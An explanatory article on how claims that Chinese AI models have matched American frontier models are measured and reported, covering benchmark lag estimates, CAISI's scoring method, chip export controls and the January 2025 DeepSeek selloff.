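# How claims that rival AI models have caught up shape race narratives and policy

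## What it means to say that a rival has caught up

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. For years, American companies have built most of them. When another developer releases a model that comes close, the developer, a newspaper or a politician often makes a parity claim, a public statement that the follower's model equals, or nearly equals, the best models. The parity claims with the largest effects have been about Chinese models. They are part of a wider race narrative, which presents AI development as a contest between countries, above all the United States and China, that one side will win. In January 2025, two models from DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, set off a selloff in which Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, lost about $589 billion of market value in a day.

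Whether such a claim is true depends on what the speaker means by "caught up", and speakers rarely say.

### The developers and their scores

The American developers at the frontier include Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also had models near the top in September 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. The main Chinese developers are Hangzhou-based DeepSeek, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the technology giant Alibaba (Qwen).

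Most of the Chinese flagships are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run their parameters (the numbers set during training). In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also requires the training data and code. Developers rarely release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Claude and GPT, by contrast, are available only as services run by their makers. Published comparisons therefore often use "open against closed" to stand in for "China against America". This is imperfect because Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have also released open-weight models.

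People compare these models mainly by benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred math or programming problems with known answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. No single benchmark covers everything, so testing firms such as Artificial Analysis combine several into an index and rank models by it.

An index number has no natural unit, so most readers cannot easily interpret a gap of 31 points. Analysts often convert the gap into a lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of an open-weight model and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier.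 By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight developer had released a better model. Raschka notes that the calculation leaves out any models the laboratories had working in private.

Other methods give different estimates of the lag. In late 2026, published estimates ranged from Raschka's figure of about three months to the six to nine months in Dan Wang's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay in Freedom Frequency.

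### Chips, and the controls on them

Building a frontier AI model and serving it to customers both take a great deal of processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes chips and the machines that make them as the foundation of the contest, since they determine how much compute each side can deploy. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, trails Nvidia in both the performance of each chip and the number produced. Multiplying the two, Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

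Part of that difference comes from American policy. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued the rules that underlie the present export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes restrictions on China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips. The rules work mainly by requiring exporters to apply for licences. The department starts from a presumption that it will refuse a licence for equipment going to a Chinese-owned factory that makes chips above certain technical thresholds. The rules also restrict what American citizens and companies may do to help such factories.

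Nvidia responded to the U.S. export limits by designing weaker chips that complied with them, including the H800, which DeepSeek says it used to train its V3 model. The U.S. government then widened the controls. It worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, and later turned to computing that foreign customers rent remotely. But in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

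To justify the 2022 rules, the department cited military uses of the chips, including for weapons of mass destruction, as well as surveillance and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to an extract in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. CSIS, a Washington think tank, read the rules that followed as an attempt to dramatically slow Chinese development, if not freeze it.

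Export controls restrict chips, while news that a Chinese model has caught up is usually about test scores. Many things besides the controls can affect those scores, so such news doesn't necessarily mean the policy has failed, even if its stated aim makes it sound that way.

### Four things "caught up" can mean

A claim that a rival has caught up may refer to its scores on published tests, its usefulness in real work, its cost, or its capacity to build the next model.

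Claims that a rival has caught up usually rest on equal test scores, the easiest kind of parity to check. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, put DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 on a composite of benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of the period counts as 100, and treated the two as matched. That seems fair on the tests alone, but GPT-4o was about seven months old when V3 came out, and OpenAI had already released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. A rival could therefore match GPT-4o's scores and still be behind the frontier.

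Usefulness is harder to establish. Benchmarks favour tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark, while paid work is often long and badly specified, and few employers publish how well models do it. Mozilla tried to get closer by measuring the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It concluded that open and closed models would do equally well on jobs under eight hours, and that open models reached eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones. Mozilla favours open models, however, and its measurements still come from tests, though longer ones. Two companies comparing the same pair of models in September 2026 could therefore have honestly disagreed about whether one had caught up.

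Claims of equal cost conflate what a developer spent on training with what customers pay. Outsiders can seldom verify training costs. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, but *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reported that many researchers doubted this. Prices are public, and a follower can charge less than the leader even when its model scores lower. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model scored three index points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, a trade-off many buyers would accept.

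The capacity to build the next model depends on money, skilled people and, above all, compute. A developer with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments at once. As AI systems take over some of the research, that developer can also run more of them, which is the core of the argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, similarly said in January 2025 that everyone would still prefer to have more compute, however efficient the methods. Many people were saying at the time that DeepSeek had made chips matter less.

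On this measure, Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a single site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate the site's power capacity, and from that its number of chips. They estimate that it has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Counting only chips in China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it somewhat understates what they can use.

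Moonshot's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that a developer can nearly match its rivals on scores while being well behind on computing capacity. The company unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The pause is direct evidence only of a shortage of chips for serving customers, but a company with that shortage has few chips to spare for experiments. By the middle of September, ABC News reported, the same model had slipped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

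### Chronology, December 2024 to December 2026

The release dates of open-weight models up to August 2026 come from Lambert. The dates for the upheaval at Nvidia come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) and Pensalwar's *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

- December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3.
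- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model.
- 27 January 2025: Nvidia's shares fall by almost 17%.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2, and Z.ai releases GLM-4.5.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, an open-weight model.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- February 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.
- April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4, which it has adapted to run best on Huawei's chips.
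- June 2026: The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which return on 1 July.
- June 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2.
- 17 July 2026: Moonshot unveils Kimi K3; the weights follow ten days later.
- August 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.3.
- September 2026: US agencies accuse Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
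- 4 November 2026: Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2.
- 12 November 2026: Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over chips that reached China.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department limits remote access to advanced chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).
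- 17 November 2026: Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: Nvidia's board reinstates Huang.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon releases the weights of Ergo, now the leading American open-weight model.
- 3 December 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 leads Raschka's comparison, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads among open-weight models.

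### From scores to conduct

A parity claim affects markets, policy and developers through a chain of people, most of whom never look at the test results. First, the developer or an outside tester produces the scores. Someone then turns them into a claim, and the wording matters. Moonshot, for example, said only that K3's performance was approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Reporters and editors often shorten the claim and drop qualifications. Investors read the news and reconsider what chipmakers and AI companies are worth. Officials and lobbyists cite the news and the share prices when they argue over export controls and regulation. Developers follow all of this and watch one another, and a company that believes a rival is only weeks behind has a reason to release its next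 model sooner and test it less.

Benchmark scores usually lead to a claim that a rival has caught up, which then affects news coverage, markets, policy and developers' conduct, in that order. An early error can affect every later step. The sequence can also stop at any point. BusinessWorld reported that when DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, the news spread worldwide but markets hardly moved. Some steps can be skipped, since a lobbyist can quote a benchmark on the day it appears.

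## How large the gap was, and why measures disagree

In April 2026 DeepSeek published test results in which its new model, V4 Pro, looked about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On 1 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek and CAISI differed mainly in which tests they counted. Faulty scores don't explain the difference, because CAISI (2026) reran one of the tests DeepSeek had reported and reproduced the result.

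### Percentages and ranks

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after it had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its figure was about 3%. Anyone who compared Stanford's March figure with Bloomberg's May figure would have concluded that China was falling behind, although Bloomberg's own figures showed the gap narrowing.

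A percentage gap depends heavily on the scale underneath it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number. In the version that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. GPT-4 is therefore "20% behind" a model three years newer. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius, so the percentage means very little. (On this index a 3% gap would be about five points, which at the pace of early 2026 is two or three months. Bloomberg's figure can't be converted this way, since it comes from a different scale.)

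Ranks, by contrast, can make a tiny difference look large. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Three American models were tied at 53, so two points separated second place from fifth.

Two weeks later the same model was thirteenth on another ranking, Agent Arena, though still first among open-weight models, according to a report on the Chinese news site IT Home (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*). Agent Arena is based on real users' sessions (more than 17,500 in this case) rather than fixed tasks. It uses users' praise, complaints and corrections, along with failed commands, to estimate how much better than average a model does. For someone deciding whether to use K3.1 Pro at work, the thirteenth place is probably more informative than the second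 place.

Fixed tests also become less useful for separating models as they age. SemiAnalysis argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that comparing all models on one set is a mistake. In results that CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 were nearly level on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with scores of 87.5% and 89.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software bugs, R1 scored 25% and GPT-5 scored 63%.

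### How CAISI turns scores into months

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but before testers can work one out they have to put all the models on one scale of ability. For this, CAISI borrows from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. If two pupils sit different exams, their marks alone don't show who is better, because one exam may have been harder. Item response theory estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who got which question right. CAISI treats each model as a pupil and each benchmark task as a question. It uses the simplest version of the method, in which the probability p that a model solves a task is

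p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). A 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. CAISI's formula gives odds of e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor however hard the task is. CAISI scales ability so that a difference of 200 points multiplies the odds by about three, and 400 points by ten.

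V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. The formula therefore gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and a 99% chance on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and nine on the second, so a benchmark made up of tasks that both models usually solve will make them look nearly equal.

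### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI's results for V4 Pro contain evidence for both answers.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
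| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Overall score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% (odds of 9 to 1) and GPT-5.5 scored 96% (24 to 1), a ratio of 2.7. On PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, V4 Pro scored 44% (about 0.8 to 1) and GPT-5.5 scored 78% (about 3.5 to 1), a ratio of 4.5. The PortBench odds are approximate because the benchmark gives partial credit. Both ratios are well below 14, partly because benchmark averages include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which lower the ratio.

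On the first six tests, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6, ahead on four and behind by one and five points on the other two. Someone who saw only these results would reasonably match V4 Pro's capabilities to February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. On the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. Including them lowers V4 Pro's overall score to about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and this produces the eight-month estimate.

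Random error is too small to matter here. CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score is ±28 points. The American frontier gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so at that rate the margin equals less than a month of progress.

The weights matter more. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. In V4 Pro's results, ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only test of hacking, so each counted for a fifth of the total. PortBench counted for a tenth. These were the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly, and together they made up half the total. The three maths tests, on which all of these models score above 90%, shared a fifth. CAISI's choice is defensible, since it stops several similar maths tests from dominating the result, but weighting all nine tests equally would probably have produced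 a shorter lag.

Leakage may help explain why V4 Pro did so much worse on those three, since questions in published tests circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. The results on the two software tests support this explanation. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found nearly the same pattern in another Chinese model, which was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, though, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and V4 Pro trails badly there too. PortBench and the hacking challenges both require a model to carry out many steps on its own, and V4 Pro may be weaker at that.

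### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek presented R1 in January 2025 as the equal of OpenAI's o1, which had come out in full the month before. The best retrospective estimate, by Raschka, puts R1 130 days behind at release. That goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. A lag of about four months was still short by the standards of the time, but SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though R1's score of 25% on the bug-fixing test suggests why programmers would have found it of limited use.

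CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, did not estimate the lag in months. It found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI's results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, were more mixed. K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, by 18 points on one mathematics test and by five on GPQA. It lost to Opus 4 by 10 points at fixing bugs and by 16 on one of the hacking tests.

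Epoch AI's average estimates are shorter than CAISI's eight months. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of leading open-weight models at three months, and for January to May 2026 it found four. Individual models can differ considerably from the average. K2 Thinking scored 145.6 on the May 2026 version of Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed nearly seven months before K2 Thinking came out. Gaps between models can also change from one version of the index to another. In October 2025 Epoch AI said the average gap of seven points was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 version those two models were less than three points apart.

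The lag tends to be longer on skills that get less attention from developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For hacking, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a hacking version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then the leaders had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

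Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the same thing more directly. It gives an open-weight model hacking tasks and looks for the closed model that did about as well. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks, but only a model almost seven months older on the network attack. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven on the network attack. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

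A few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was near the top on general benchmarks, but its hacking ability was far behind that of the leading American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the point where they could run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack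 in one of ten attempts.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the contrast. If Moonshot had trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs, K3 would have seen few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a developer that put less effort into training its model to hack would get similar scores. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured the most those models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

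Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer three months later. In Moonshot's own tests, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, found that it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, the closed frontier of June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Another poor result on security tests might have been expected, since *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The match with Mythos 5 implies a lag of four or five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

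Raschka's 64 days for K3.1 Pro is much shorter, partly because it reflects general ability. It also depends on which release date is used. Raschka uses 4 November, when the weights came out, but customers could use the model from 23 October, which would make the gap 52 days. Five days after the weights came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, five points above the previous best.

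The table sets the makers' claims beside the measurements. A dash means that no claim of parity enters the comparison.

| Release | Model | What its maker claimed | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Equal to OpenAI's o1 | Raschka: 130 days |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | — | CAISI: behind on almost every test, no figure in months |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | — | CAISI: more than 5 months on software and hacking tasks; Epoch AI: nearly 7 months, from its index scores |
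| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Test results level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (about 2 months) | CAISI: 8 months; AISI: 5 to more than 7 months (hacking) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | CAISI: 6 months overall, 4 for hacking; AISI: 4 to 7 months (hacking) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Approaching Anthropic's Fable | Raschka: 95 days; UK AISI and CAISI: far behind on hacking, no figure in months |
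| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | — | Mantell and Stewart: 6 to 7 months in October (hacking) |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Test results level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Raschka: 64 days, rising to 93 by 3 December; AISI: 4 to 5 months (hacking) |

No measurement supports a claim of full parity with the best American model at the time. Most estimates of the gap fall between two and eight months, with the shortest from general benchmarks and the longest from private tests and long tasks.

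### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI's overall estimate of eight months is the longest, and there are reasons to be suspicious of it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so a government is evaluating its own country's rivals. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench to see whether it is fair, though this is hard to avoid because publishing the test would let it leak into training data.

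In its defence, CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, which would rule out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well. It could still have chosen tests on which Chinese models were likely to do badly, although hacking and software engineering are obvious things for a government to test. CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese developers. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

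The objection about tuning seems stronger. A model's score depends on its instructions, the software that lets it use tools and how much text it may produce, and a developer knows how to set these up for its own model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, a drop about as large as V4 Pro's deficit to GPT-5.5 on GPQA. CAISI did use Z.ai's prompt, and it ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and much of V4 Pro's deficit came from long tasks, where CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent software. That software may still suit some models better than others. UK AISI, which also did no special tuning, says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly.

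An error of this sort could plausibly account for one or two of the eight months, but is unlikely to account for six, because UK AISI and Epoch AI also find lags of four months or more on hacking.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these estimates compare released models, and developers finish models before they release them. Occasionally part of that delay is visible, as when Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Any lag measured from the public release is therefore about two weeks too short. It isn't publicly known how long Google had been using the model internally before 30 September.

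Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so these models change the gap only if one country's are further ahead of its released models than the other's. American companies have far more compute to train models they don't release, and more reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking. So the true gap is probably wider than the published estimates, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much.

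## How test scores became news that China had caught up

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a short note on its website that began "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the accompanying paper, claimed only in its abstract that R1 was comparable to o1 "on reasoning tasks", meaning mathematics, programming and similar problems. So DeepSeek itself dropped the first qualification, in its website note. A week later, Fortune wrote that China seemed to have caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it.

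### R1 beside o1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who wrote the paper, tested R1 on 20 benchmarks and had scores for o1 on ten of them.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
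| DROP (questions about a text) | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Codeforces (share of human contestants beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 each lead on five tests. R1's leads are all 2.5 points or less, and on AIME its lead is about a fifth of one problem out of 30. o1 leads by four points in graduate-level science, by eight in editing code and by 17 on short factual questions. "Comparable on reasoning tasks" seems a fair summary. "On par with o1" is a little generous, and neither phrase supports a conclusion about whole countries.

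Guo and colleagues say they took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model is hard to reach from mainland China. The table therefore compares each company's tests of its own model, and the test set-up can greatly affect scores. DeepSeek reported 49% for R1 on the bug-fixing test, while CAISI later reported 25%. The researchers also acknowledged that R1 was sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering because they had done little training on such tasks.

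The comparison also could not cover models that OpenAI had not released, such as o1's successor, o3, which it had announced in December 2024. The Decoder mentioned o3 in the week R1 came out, and added that only practical use would show whether R1 really matched o1.

### The $5.6 million

The second part of the story was that DeepSeek had done all this for $5.6 million. That number did not come from the R1 paper. As heise online's *Deepseek-R1* pointed out later that year, the January version gave no figures for cost or hardware.

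The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek published in December 2024 about V3, the model it then turned into R1. DeepSeek counted about 2.788 million hours of H800 chip use in V3's official training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour to get $5.576 million. The figure is an estimate of the run's cost at that price, not an amount from DeepSeek's accounts.

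DeepSeek itself wrote that the sum excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed.) *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists other things the figure leaves out, including salaries, data and failed training runs. The figure also leaves out most of the hardware's price, since it covers only about two months' rent on some 2,000 chips.

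On the morning of 27 January, Goldman and Egan left out these limits in *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging*, a CNN story. They wrote that the company had spent "just $5.6 million training its newest AI model", but the newest model was R1 and the figure was for V3. They then compared the cost of that one training run with the "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" that American companies spend on their AI technologies, which covers whole research programmes.

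MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* (2025) went further. It reported that OpenAI had spent $1 billion training various versions of ChatGPT, while DeepSeek claimed to have built "a comparably good chatbot" for under $5.6 million. DeepSeek had made no such claim. MoneyWeek presented the cost of one training run as the cost of the product, and a reader could easily have taken it for the cost of the company.

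Another version may have started from a price. The full headline of VentureBeat's early report, *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, included "at 95% less cost", which referred to what customers pay to use the model. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune on 27 January, in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia’s AI dominance*, that DeepSeek had developed R1 "by some estimates" at 3% to 5% of the cost of o1. She didn't name the estimates, and OpenAI had not published o1's development cost. Since 95% less means 5% of the cost, which is within the range Nolan gave, someone probably mistook a usage price for a development cost.

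Researchers repeated the figure too. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) wrote *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, within about two weeks of R1's release. They put V3's cost at approximately $5.6 million, "1/50th of the costs of other comparable models". They cited CNBC and the BBC for the $5.6 million, although their references also included V3's technical report. They cited a blog post for the fiftieth. They noted that some people doubted the costs and others found them plausible.

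*Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, argues that the usual comparison of V3's cost with that of its American rivals was not like for like, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had never explained what their own cost figures covered. They might have meant a single training run, since renting 30,000 chips for 50 days at $3 per chip per hour already comes to $108 million. They might also have included failed runs, data and staff, and Epoch AI estimates that staff alone account for 30% to 50% of the total.

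On 26 December 2024, a month before the panic, Willison's *DeepSeek v3* offered a better comparison. It compared V3's chip-hours with those of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model. Meta had used 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, for a model that looked weaker. An elevenfold saving is impressive, but anyone who compared $5.6 million with CNN's "hundreds of millions or billions" would have inferred a saving of more than thirtyfold, and possibly several hundredfold.

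### The week between release and panic

By 27 January, the cost figure had been public for a month and R1's scores for a week. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, reminded readers of Fortune's newsletter the day after the selloff that the magazine had already covered the company more than once. The main change over the weekend of 25 and 26 January was that the company got more attention.

The impression that China had caught up came partly from Apple's App Store, where DeepSeek's free app reached first place in the download chart, ahead of ChatGPT. App charts reflect recent downloads, so they tend to rank an app that people have just heard of above one that most interested people already have. They don't measure how capable a model is, but reporters conflated popularity with capability. *'AI's Sputnik moment'* (2025), an article on the Irish news site The Journal, reported that the app had topped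 both Apple's and Google's charts and described this as a move that had stunned insiders "with its ability to match its US competitors".

The Sputnik comparison came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who posted on X on Sunday 26 January that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Fortune ran the comparison in a headline by nine the next morning, New York time, before the stock market opened (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The phrase was short and alarming, which suited headlines, and it likened a software release to an episode of the Cold War.

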